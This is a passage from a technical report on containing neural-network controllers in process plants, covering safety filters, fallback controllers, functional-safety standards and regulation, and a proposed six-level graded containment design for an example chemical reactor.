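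A projection layer at the end of the network gives a firmer guarantee by moving every output into the permitted set. *Pinet* (2025) does this for convex sets, where every point on a straight line between two permitted commands is also permitted. Goertzen and colleagues handle nonlinear constraints by approximating them with linear ones and correcting the output repeatedly. Under certain conditions, this brings the output as close to full compliance as the designer wants.

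*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear constraints, including ones that depend on the current measurements. If the network's first answer breaks a constraint, CAffNet takes different subsets of the constraints and, for each subset, finds a command that satisfies it exactly. It discards commands that violate other constraints and picks the remaining one closest to the first answer. A second network learns to choose among the commands that satisfy a subset, so the correction doesn't have to follow the shortest path. In tests, CAffNet produced no violations, and its error was 73% lower than that of a network trained with penalties. The guarantee assumes that an acceptable output exists for every input.

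The number of subsets can grow quickly. For the reactor, eight range limits and one joint rule on four outputs would give 255 subsets. A lighter version uses only single constraints and subsets of the largest useful size, which reduces the number to 135.

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on a simulated robot that had to move past three obstacles. The networks learned how early to intervene while learning to control the robot.

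| Method | Average cost | Violations | Test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary filter, poorly chosen α | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| Ordinary filter, well chosen α | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| CAffNet, α learned in training | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

The cost measures how far the commands departed from those of a standard controller that ignored the obstacles. Choosing α well reduced this cost more than building the constraints into the network did. CAffNet's cost varied considerably between its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. A plain network trained with penalties violated constraints in 2.67% of cases, and HardNet, an older projection method, in 2.97%. The plain network's test took only 0.44 seconds, so CAffNet spent most of its computing time enforcing the constraints.

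In another example, a plain network with an added filter steered the robot into a gap between obstacles, and the filter intervened too late to keep the robot from getting stuck. CAffNet avoided the gap. A separate filter still has the advantage that it can run on its own hardware, like a backup controller on a separate chip.

### What the guarantee depends on

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out an argument for certifying an aircraft with a neural-network controller and an active set invariance filter. The argument requires evidence about the vehicle model, outside disturbances, delays and how closely the vehicle follows its commands. It covers only hazards that the constraints express. The reactor's rule, for instance, does not protect against a leaking seal.

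If the network keeps proposing (0.2, 0.6), a correct filter holds the reactor's worst-case temperature at 100 °C. The following errors raise it, unless the separate safety system intervenes first:

| What is wrong | Where the worst-case temperature settles |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 °C |
| Scale in the jacket halves the cooling | 104 °C |
| Coolant valve is stuck shut, but the filter assumes it follows commands | 110 °C |
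| Thermometer reads 12 °C too low | 112 °C |

Like the backup's decision module, the filter needs an estimate of the unreacted material. If that estimate is 40 MJ too low, the calculated worst-case temperature will be 5 °C too low.

The rule must also hold between control steps. With 10-second steps, α(*h*) = 0.0025*h* lets the margin shrink by at most 2.5% per step. If α(*h*) were 0.25*h* instead, the filter would let the margin shrink fast enough to run out in four seconds, before the next check.

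### When no acceptable command exists

Suppose an operator switches the filter on when the worst-case temperature is 90 °C and the valves are at (0.2, 0.6). In one step, the coolant valve can open only to 0.26 and the feed valve can close only to 0.48. The best the filter can achieve is 0.26 − 2 × 0.48 = −0.70, which is below the required −0.5. Autenrieb and colleagues' test for whether a solution exists makes the same calculation, by moving every actuator as far as it can go in the helpful direction.

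The test also distinguishes a problem that has no solution from one that the solver failed to solve. In the researchers' benchmark, one general-purpose solver failed on 7 of 1,920 solvable problems, all close to becoming unsolvable. When a solver fails this way, another method can still find a safe command. When the problem has no solution, the filter needs a response that the designer chose in advance.

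In the reactor, the filter could send the best available command, (0.26, 0.48). The worst-case temperature would then rise by 0.35 K over the next 10 seconds instead of the permitted 0.25 K. At the next step, the valves can move far enough to satisfy the rule again, so a small extra margin covers the 0.10 K excess.

Sometimes no command satisfies every rule. If the feed pump needs its valve at least 0.4 open and low water pressure limits the coolant command to 0.2, the left side of the rule can't rise above −0.6. The filter then has to give up one of the requirements or hand the plant to a backup that can stop the pump. Some designers let the solver break a constraint at a high penalty, so that it always returns an answer. The software must then report any violation, because the returned command may be unsafe.

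Rowanhill and colleagues therefore ask for mathematical evidence that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions at once. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee a solution throughout the safe set for some linear systems. But one of its examples places no limit on the actuator's command, so the result wouldn't carry over directly to a plant whose valves have a limited range.

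### How a filter can hide a failing controller

A filter can keep a plant safe without keeping it near its intended operating point. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a filter can create new resting points, including stable ones that the plant returns to after a disturbance.

The reactor reaches such a point if the network keeps proposing (0.2, 0.6). The filter eventually sends (0.4, 0.2), so the feed adds 160 kW of potential heat and the coolant removes 160 kW. The thermometer could still read 70 °C, but the vessel would hold enough unreacted material to reach the 240 MJ limit. The valve positions look ordinary and no temperature alarm sounds, even though the network has stopped responding to the plant.

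*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests measuring how often a filter intervenes, how much it changes the commands and how close the plant is to its limits when the filter intervenes. The paper also states that run time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Frequent intervention can be a reason to widen the response, but the count also depends on the task. In a flight simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues, the filter changed 1,088 of 2,200 commands and kept the aircraft within its limit. The researchers had deliberately set a target beyond that limit for 1,100 steps (11 seconds), so the high count probably reflected the test more than a faulty controller.

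For the reactor, a correction that stays large and keeps moving the same valves in the same direction would be a clearer warning. Engineers can detect such a correction only if they record the network's proposed commands as well as the ones that reach the valves.

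## What do operating plants and safety rules require today?

The best-documented plants with learned controllers keep their conventional safety equipment and switch off the entire learned controller when something goes wrong. Current rules and official guidance support both practices. None of the rules or guidance discussed here specifies which faults justify shutting off only some of a learned controller's outputs.

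### Two valves at a chemical plant

The most detailed accounts come from a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant and from the cooling systems of Google's data centres.

| | Distillation column | Data-centre cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Two valves | Fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment |
| Limits | Existing interlocks; the controller aims to keep the liquid level within 5% of its target | Safety constraints, checked in the cloud and again on site |
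| Fallback | The plant's ordinary control system | A neutral state, or the site's conventional control rules |
| What triggers it | Plant staff | A violated constraint, or an operator at any time |
| Published record of its use | None | None |

ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, owns the column and uses it to purify butadiene, one of the raw materials. The controller, from the automation company Yokogawa, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries commands and learns from a score of the results. The two valves have to hold the liquid level steady while the column uses as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had failed at this, so operators had moved the valves by hand.

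The companies introduced the controller in stages. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers trained it in a simulator, tested it against past operating data, and then gave it live measurements while experienced operators judged its instructions. Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, adds that operators entered the proposed valve settings by hand at this stage. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022.

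The plant kept its interlocks, and its control system works alongside emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The companies also planned how to respond if the learned controller malfunctioned. Plant staff told Yokogawa they could simply stop it and return to normal operation.

That fallback presumably means returning to manual control, because the ordinary control system had never managed to automate these valves. One employee remarked that a person can't operate both valves at once, as the learned controller does. Slower, clumsier control may be good enough for a column whose level drifts gradually, but the safety function in the example reactor has only 1.6 minutes after the trip point.

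Operators may also hesitate to stop the controller. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa doesn't report whether anyone stopped it. In the reactor, a phone call could use up most of the time available, so an operator would need permission in advance.

After almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems, stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and 40% less steam than under manual control. These results come from the supplier and its customer, and a good year is limited evidence of safety in any case. If a system runs for *t* hours without a dangerous failure, and its failure rate is constant, the rate is below about 3/*t* with 95% confidence. For a full year that gives

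3 / 8,760 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one dangerous failure every four months. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper end of SIL 1 for a function that acts continuously, the controller would have to run for about 34 years without one. Nobody has claimed a SIL for this controller, and the conventional safety equipment means that nobody has to.

Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after maintenance modified the plant, and presented this as a sign of robustness. But its case study describes a new, more stable version that started after the scheduled shutdown. If the controller did need adjusting, that would matter for containment, because equipment also changes without being scheduled, for example when scale builds up in the reactor's jacket.

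The technology has since spread to larger installations. In 2025, Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco announced that several learned controllers of this type were running acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant.

### Cooling a data centre, and holding a plasma

Google's system controls more equipment and has a more elaborate fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes cloud software that collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions it has low confidence in and picks the combination that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

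If the learned controller violates a constraint, the system automatically and gradually switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. They don't define this state or report how often the system has used it. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over.

As with the reactor's backup controller, a switch that acts only after a constraint is violated needs that constraint set well inside the real danger limit. If the reactor's decision module checked only every five minutes, the vessel could warm by 15 K between checks, and the backup would have to take over at 100 − 4 − 15 = 81 °C instead of 95.5 °C. Google's system monitors its constraints continuously, so a slow decision cycle doesn't delay its fallback in the same way.

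The constraints also reduce performance somewhat. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, and say they deliberately kept the controller within a narrow operating range. The earlier version, which only made recommendations to staff, had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures may have different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the constraints reduced savings.

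In a separate Google project, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) report that a reinforcement-learning controller could safely and effectively regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours (*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*).

Shutting off a single output makes much less sense in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. All the magnetic coils act on the same plasma, so if one drops out, the right commands for the others change too. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that commanded 19 coils at the Swiss TCV tokamak 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. Each experiment lasts only seconds, so ending one early is a much smaller loss than shutting down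 a chemical plant.

### The international report on AI and functional safety

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but imposes no requirements.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they can affect a safety function. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function, because designers have separated it sufficiently and controlled its behaviour.

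The reactor's network belongs in level C unless something else limits its behaviour. Earlier, the cooling failed once in ten years and the high-temperature trip failed on 1 call in 200, so the vessel passed its limit about once in 2,000 years. Suppose the network's errors push the vessel to the trip point once a year as well. The trip then has to act 1.1 times a year, and the vessel passes its limit

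1.1 × 0.005 = 0.0055 times a year,

or about once in 180 years. The safety system is exactly as reliable as before, but accidents are eleven times as frequent. Running the network in an isolated part of the computer protects the safety software without changing this figure, since the network still moves the feed valve.

A second scale rates how well engineers can justify the technology itself. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods reduces the risk enough for Class III. TR 5469 expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. For levels A to C, it assumes all learning happens during development. The Neural Simplex design retrains the network while the plant runs, so it would fit only level D.

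One passage comes close to the problem of errors that spread across outputs. In conventional safety software, engineers assign each risk its own countermeasures and usually design them not to interfere with one another, so they can test each one separately. They can't do this with a trained model. If the reactor's engineers add training data to improve the coolant command when the jacket is dirty, the new data may also change how the network handles a failing heater, so they would have to repeat the tests for every hazard. TR 5469 suggests dividing a network into modules as one practical way to make it easier to trace and verify, but doesn't connect those modules to partial shutdowns.

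### Switching, constraints and redundancy in TR 5469

TR 5469 describes three architectures for containing a learned component. In the first, a monitor detects a possible failure and switches to a backup built without AI. The backup may be another controller or a "failsafe null action", such as powering off. Powering off would not suit the reactor's agitator.

The monitor may examine the network's inputs, outputs or internal values. If the monitor itself uses AI, the designer has to consider how independent it is of the network. For a plant that takes time to respond, the monitor must also make sure that the plant can still reach a safe state, which is the condition that defines the recoverable set. TR 5469 tells developers to consider which kinds of intervention can work around a fault. It doesn't discuss how much of the system an intervention should affect, though a rule about this would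 belong there.

The second architecture keeps the network's commands within a safe range. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a network so much that it merely imitates the limiter and no longer offers any benefit. For plants with slow dynamics, it recommends barrier functions, the method behind the reactor's safety filter. It also notes that such a filter doesn't actively steer the plant back towards safer conditions, so designers can use the barrier function to trigger a conventional controller that does.

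The third architecture combines the outputs of several learned components by a vote or some other method. The final text is more permissive about this than the draft. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the draft, presented this redundancy as the option for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits are available. The published version lists all three architectures side by side, and a note adds that any one of them is sufficient.

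The earlier evidence that separately trained models share errors supports the draft's order. TR 5469 describes such models as unlikely to fail on the same test cases, but it recommends diversity in development teams, training data, sensors, hardware and the type of AI. It also advises designers who rely on redundancy to show by simulation that the networks have no common-cause failures, though a simulation can show this only for the situations it includes.

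### The specification that will follow

A set of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. It covers almost the same subjects as TR 5469: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements, and Part 2 will contain the guidance. The committee registered both as new projects in May 2024. In February 2025 the German standards body, DIN, started a project to adopt Part 1, which it lists as *Artificial intelligence*.

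ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Experts can change the technical content of a committee draft, so a designer who follows it now may have to revise the work later. An example of a controller that loses only some of its outputs would fit well in Part 3.

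### Advice from the cyber security agencies

In December 2025, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand joined them. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

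In Section 4.2, on failsafe mechanisms, the agencies want an AI system to "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. They point out that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. Operators should therefore cover these failures in their existing safety and incident response procedures, and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. The procedures should cover attacks on the AI system as well as its own malfunctions.

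In other sections, the agencies recommend more specifically that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds at which this happens, and limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decisions. For the reactor, a threshold might be a temperature of 80.5 °C or ten minutes of corrections to the feed command by a safety filter. The agencies leave these choices to each plant. Like the plants in Japan and at Google, they treat the AI system as one unit to bypass or replace, with no intermediate step in which it keeps some of its outputs.

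A person in the loop is not always a sufficient safeguard. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The distillation column at ENEOS Materials illustrates the second risk, because its fallback relies on people who now rarely move its valves. Regular practice would help keep that fallback usable.

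The agencies' firmest guidance concerns large language models, which can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. A language model therefore shouldn't decide which of the reactor's outputs to shut off, even if it could explain its choice convincingly. The agencies don't extend this warning to all learned models, and they mention that some modern local controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state.

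They also caution that current AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. A safety controller's certificate may not cover a learned controller bought from the same supplier.

### European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. If one of these performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying it.

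The Regulation also sets design requirements for machines whose control systems evolve and act with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The system may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning. Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the records must be kept for a year.

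It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The rule on independent assessment applies only to safety functions, so it would not cover a learned controller that runs a machine while a conventional system protects people. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the controller separate from the safety system, as the plants already do.

For machines that work together, the Regulation requires stop controls that can also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. This is the closest the Regulation comes to a rule on scope. It sets a minimum for what a stop must cover, whether or not any of the machines uses AI, but gives no test for when a designer may leave some of a learned controller's outputs in service.

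### When the safety controller is the target

The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed why this requirement has to cover the safety system. The attackers reached the plant's safety controllers and tried to reprogram them with malicious software later named Triton. According to FireEye, the security firm that investigated, some of the controllers then detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down, which led to the discovery of the attack.

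The controllers' internal checks, which worked much like those that trigger an F-STOP in a Siemens controller, caught the attackers because the attackers had made a mistake. A more careful change could have passed these checks, as a mistyped trip temperature would, and the plant would have seemed to work normally until it needed the trip.

Every method of containing a learned controller has settings that an attacker could change. An attacker could raise a monitor's alarm threshold, enlarge the set of states from which the backup controller is assumed to be able to recover, or weaken the rule in a safety filter. Graded containment adds another target, the table that links each alarm to the outputs it shuts off. Changing one entry could leave the network in control of the coolant valve during a fault that should have shut off that output.

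A learned controller can also open a new route into the plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. A controller that runs in the cloud, like Google's, has to send commands into that network. The local check on those commands then becomes an important barrier, and it works only if nobody can alter it through the same connection.

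Physical measures help because remote software can't undo them. Many safety controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program. At the Saudi plant, the switch had reportedly been left in the position that allows changes. For the reactor, engineers could store the alarm thresholds and the shut-off table in the safety controller, lock it with the key, and give the operator a hard-wired button that disconnects the network from all four actuators.

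## How could graded containment be designed for a learned controller?

Graded containment could size each response according to which outputs depend on one another, instead of which output looked wrong. The six-level design below combines the limits, filters, backup controllers and trips described so far. It is a proposal, not an established method, and its figures are invented for the example reactor.

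Four outputs are too few to show every level of containment, so in this example the learned controller also operates the transfer pump and heater of the tank that supplies the reactant. One neural network computes the reactor's four commands and another computes the tank's two.

| Level | Trigger | Safe values | Time limit | Condition for return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Permanent command limits | None; always active | Feed at most 0.8, moving at most 0.12 per 10-second step; agitator at least 0.5 | None | Never lifted |
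| 2. Joint correction | Proposed commands break the safety filter's rule | Nearest joint command that obeys the rule | 5 minutes of unbroken correction | Automatic, once the proposals obey the rule |
| 3. Reactor group to conventional loops | Reactor at 80.5 °C, level 2 out of time, or a joint alarm on the reactor's commands | Feed closed, heater off, agitator at fixed speed; coolant fully open down to 75 °C, then on a temperature loop | Temperature must stop rising within 160 seconds | Staged return of the reactor network |
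| 4. Learned controller off all outputs | A cause that both networks may share, or a second level 3 transfer in one batch | As level 3, with the tank's pump and heater also on conventional loops | In force within 10 seconds; may last until the batch ends | Staged return of each network |
| 5. Unit trip | Separate safety system reads 85 °C, or the agitator stops | Feed shut-off valve closed, coolant open, heater off, agitator on its backup supply | 1.6 minutes | Operator finds the cause, releases the restart lock and restarts on conventional loops |
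| 6. Plant trip | Feed still flowing 20 seconds after a unit trip; fire, gas leak or loss of cooling water | As level 5, with the tank's pump and heater off and its outlet closed | The same 1.6 minutes, counted from 85 °C | Inspection of the whole plant, then as level 5 |

The limit on the agitator supports the joint correction, because the filter's rule holds only in a well-mixed vessel. The five minutes come from the rate at which the filter lets the safety margin shrink, 0.25% a second. If the network keeps proposing too much feed, correction starts with a margin of 20 K, and after 300 seconds

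20 × e^(−0.0025 × 300) = 9.4 K

remains. Ten minutes would leave 4.5 K. Level 3 is a Simplex takeover, so it uses the switching temperature and the 160 seconds calculated earlier for the backup controller.

A fault can skip levels. If a single network computed all six commands, level 3 would not exist, and an alarm on any command would lead to level 4. The trips are part of the separate safety system and work through its shutdown groups, whatever the learned controller is doing.

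### Which outputs belong together

Two outputs belong together if one network or sensor can make both of them wrong, or if the plant is unsafe when one changes and the other does not. The response then covers every output linked to the one that raised the alarm. Five faults give this principle a first test:

| Fault | Where the symptom appears | If only that output is shut off | If the response follows the links |
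| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First feature of the reactor network too high | Feed | Coolant stays too low and heater too high | All four reactor outputs change over |
| Second feature too high | Heater | Nothing changes, since the error has already turned it off | All four change over |
| One damaged weight in the feed valve's row | Feed | The fault is contained | Three sound outputs change over as well |
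| Coolant valve stuck shut | Coolant | The vessel keeps heating | Feed closes too |
| Faulty thermometer that both networks read | Any output | Five outputs still depend on it | All six change over |

In the second fault, the heater has the largest error, but the danger comes from the coolant, which is 0.24 too high and cools the vessel by about 0.7 K a minute. By the time the vessel cools to 60 °C, the reaction runs at half speed and more than half of the incoming reactant collects unreacted. An engineer who responded only to the heater alarm would not stop this buildup.

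Following the links avoids a dangerous omission in all five cases, but it makes the response to the damaged weight wider than necessary. Five chosen examples don't prove the principle, and it depends on a complete list of links. An engineer who forgets that both networks read the same thermometer will make the groups too small.

### Overriding one output while the network keeps running

A learned controller computes each part of a joint command as if the plant will carry out the whole command. Suppose a monitor closes the feed valve but leaves the reactor network in control of the coolant, and the network receives no signal that the valve has closed. For each degree below 70 °C, the two-feature network used earlier raises the feed command by 0.027 and lowers the coolant command by 0.017.

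Once the remaining reactant is used up, nothing heats the vessel (ignoring the heater), but the coolant valve is still half open for a reaction that has ended. After about 28 minutes the vessel is at 47.5 °C, and the feed command has reached

0.40 + 22.5 × 0.8/30 = 1.0,

or fully open. If the monitor now releases the valve, reactant flows into a vessel where the reaction runs at about a fifth of its normal speed. The permanent limits and the filter would soften this, but the network's proposal is still badly wrong. Control engineers know a similar problem as windup, in which a controller keeps increasing its command because the actuator isn't responding. Their usual remedy is to feed the actuator's real position back to the controller. A network can use that signal only if its training included it.

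An override can also move the plant into conditions that the training data did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, using a real robot arm with an obstacle across its direct path. They tested two vision-language-action models with and without a safety filter. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

| Model and task | Success without filter | With filter | With filter, after training on varied paths | With filter, after training on avoiding obstacles |
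| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, put sponge in basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, put sponge in basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every unfiltered trial, including those in which it finished the task. The filter prevented every collision, but it left the arm in positions from which π0.5 could rarely finish. Task completion fell much less for GR00T N1.5, and its gain on the first task is too small to be meaningful with only 20 trials. All the training sets had 200 demonstrations, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than the amount.

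Huang and colleagues also prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to filtered operation whenever those demonstrations resemble filtered operation more than the ordinary ones do. This result concerns coverage and doesn't guarantee success. The retrained π0.5 models still needed the filter. Without it, they collided in 20% to 35% of trials with familiar obstacles and in 50% to 65% with unfamiliar ones. The filter corrected the arm's whole movement, so the experiment is more directly relevant to level 2 than to overriding a single valve.

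Repeated correction is a problem in itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a controller trained without its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened repeatedly and the system chattered. The paper proposes training the controller with the filter on, and proves that this does not reduce performance in the long run. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, so that the controller learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. Engineers should therefore train the reactor's network with levels 1 and 2 switched on and, as the design does, treat five minutes of unbroken correction as a fault.

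### Training a network to lose an output

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) trains a robot controller for actuators that weaken or fail. Each joint's command is multiplied by a health value from 0 to 1, so a joint at 0.3 delivers 30% of what the controller commands. A second network estimates every joint's health from the last ten steps of measurements and commands, and the controller uses these estimates as extra inputs.

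Controllers trained with weakened joints performed much better when they also received estimates of each joint's health. On flat ground, a simulated four-legged robot scored 12.4 with ordinary training, 18.2 after training with weakened joints and 36.1 with the estimates added. A simulated arm stacked cubes in 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4% of trials under the same three arrangements. Replacing the separate estimates with one figure for overall damage lowered performance to 82.3% of the full method's, so it helps to know which joint is weak. The full method still failed to beat ordinary training in about 18% of the conditions tested on the arm.

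A containment system sets the overrides itself, so it can tell the network which outputs are overridden and at what value, without having to estimate either. But the network must have learned what this signal means, and its training has to imitate the right kind of loss. Multiplying a command by zero imitates a feed valve that closes, but not a coolant valve that a safety output holds fully open. *FT-WBC* (2026) similarly distinguishes two faults in a legged robot with an arm. A weakened motor delivers a fraction of its torque, whereas a locked joint stays within 0.05 radians of one angle whatever the command.

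Losing an actuator may also call for a different goal. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), knee faults were generally the hardest to handle and often made the robot switch to a three-legged gait. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes a case where both hind legs fail and the robot has to drag its body. Likewise, a reactor network that has lost its feed valve should switch its goal from production to finishing the current batch.

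Such training can make a controller worse in some conditions. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) introduced a random fault in 80% of training episodes. Average performance across the training conditions rose, but under some faults the controller did worse than an ordinary one.

Grouping the outputs reduces the number of cases that engineers have to train and test for. There are 62 ways to take away some but not all of six outputs. If the containment system only takes away the reactor's four outputs together or the tank's two together, there are two cases. *FT-WBC* takes a similar approach in training, impairing all three joints of one leg in 95% of the faulty episodes.

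Most of these results come from simulated robots. In process control, *Data based fault tolerant model predictive control* reports three strategies that detect common sensor and actuator faults in a simulated refinery unit, then compensate for them or reconfigure the controller. A model predictive controller calculates its commands from an explicit model of the plant. Engineers can therefore specify that a valve is fixed in position and have the controller recalculate its other commands, but an ordinary neural network has no equivalent setting.

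### Adapting one layer after a fault

A network can also change some of its weights after an actuator fails. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) do this for a simulated spacecraft that turns using four reaction wheels. A conventional controller computes the basic command, and a six-layer network adds a correction for faults and disturbances.

Before use, the researchers add small random changes to each layer in turn and simulate the effect on the tracking error. They then choose to adapt the layer whose changes reduce the error most, in this case the fourth. During operation, a formula adjusts that layer's weights in proportion to the tracking error passed back through the network. A second term in the formula pulls the weights towards zero so they can't grow without limit. Under the stated assumptions, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until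 it is within a fixed bound, though not necessarily to zero.

In the test, one wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness and another lost 75%, and the two faults overlapped for five seconds. Adapting the fourth layer gave a smaller error than adapting the first layer, the fifth layer or no layer. Taheri and colleagues then added a fault estimator. An estimate of 40% for the wheel that had lost 50% improved the tracking, but an estimate of 45% for the wheel that had lost 75% made it worse, so a poor estimate can be worse than having no estimate.

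The method doesn't apply to an output that a safety system has passivated. Its proof requires every actuator to keep some effectiveness, and a passivated output has none. The fourth layer contributes to every command the network gives, which helps with compensation but works against containment. Each adjustment also produces an untested network. In the six-level design, a network may adapt only while it has no control of the plant.

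### Start narrow and escalate, or start wide and narrow?

The choice depends on how likely the error is to be confined to the narrow scope. Let a narrow stop cost 1 and full withdrawal cost 10, and let a missed spread add 1,000. If the error is confined with probability *p*, starting narrow is cheaper when

1 + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) < 10,

which requires *p* to be above 99.1%. For a narrow cost *N*, a wide cost *W* and an added cost *M*, the threshold is 1 − (*W* − *N*)/*M*.

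| Narrow stop | Full withdrawal | Missed spread adds | Narrow is cheaper if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

These figures assume that nobody notices a spread until it does damage. If a monitor catches a spread in time, the result is a full withdrawal instead of an accident. The threshold in the original example falls to 98.2% if the monitor catches half of the spreads, 91.7% if it catches 90%, and 54.8% if it catches 99%.

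For a broken wire, *p* is close to 1, so the response should start narrow. An error inside a shared network is more likely to spread. In the reactor's original 708-number network, a random fault in the stored numbers had a 37% chance of directly affecting only one output. Even with a monitor that catches 99% of spreads, starting narrow would give an average loss of 13.5, compared with 10 for full withdrawal. Many spreads would do no harm, which lowers *M*, but with an *M* of 100 and no monitor, *p* would still have to reach 91% to justify starting narrow.

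Starting with a narrow response also takes time, because the system has to wait to see whether it has worked. The design therefore tries its narrower responses well below 85 °C.

When the response starts wide, engineers can narrow it later by returning the tank's network to service once they have ruled out a shared cause. If this cuts the loss due to withdrawal from 10 to 3, the threshold for starting narrow rises to 99.8%, as in the last row of the table. Even without later narrowing, withdrawal causes fairly little disruption because conventional loops keep the plant running, so it is a better first response to a doubtful alarm than a full trip.

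### Separate networks for separate groups

Giving each output its own network raises *p* by removing shared arithmetic. Replacing the reactor's original network with four networks of 16 units each, all reading the same six measurements, would cut the adjustable numbers from 708 to 516. A fault in any one network would then directly affect only one output. But each output could use only 16 features instead of 64.

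Separate networks also lose coordination. If the feed command rises by 0.1, the extra reactant eventually releases about 50 kW. A joint network can open the coolant valve at the same moment, but a separate coolant network can respond only after the temperature changes, and a full degree takes at least 160 seconds. The coolant network could receive the feed command as an input, but then an error in the feed network would again enter the coolant calculation. The measured feed flow is a better input because the coolant should respond to the real flow even when the feed is wrong.

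Process engineers face the same choice between one large model predictive controller and several small ones. A large controller can coordinate more of the plant, but small ones are easier to maintain, and operators can switch one off without losing the rest.

In the example plant, the sensible place to divide the controller is between the reactor and the tank. Dividing the reactor's four outputs among separate networks would help engineers find the faulty one, but the feed, coolant and agitator depend on one another physically, so most responses to a fault would still have to cover them together. The heater is an exception, because the reactor is safe without it at its normal temperature. If the heater had its own network, it could be shut off alone.

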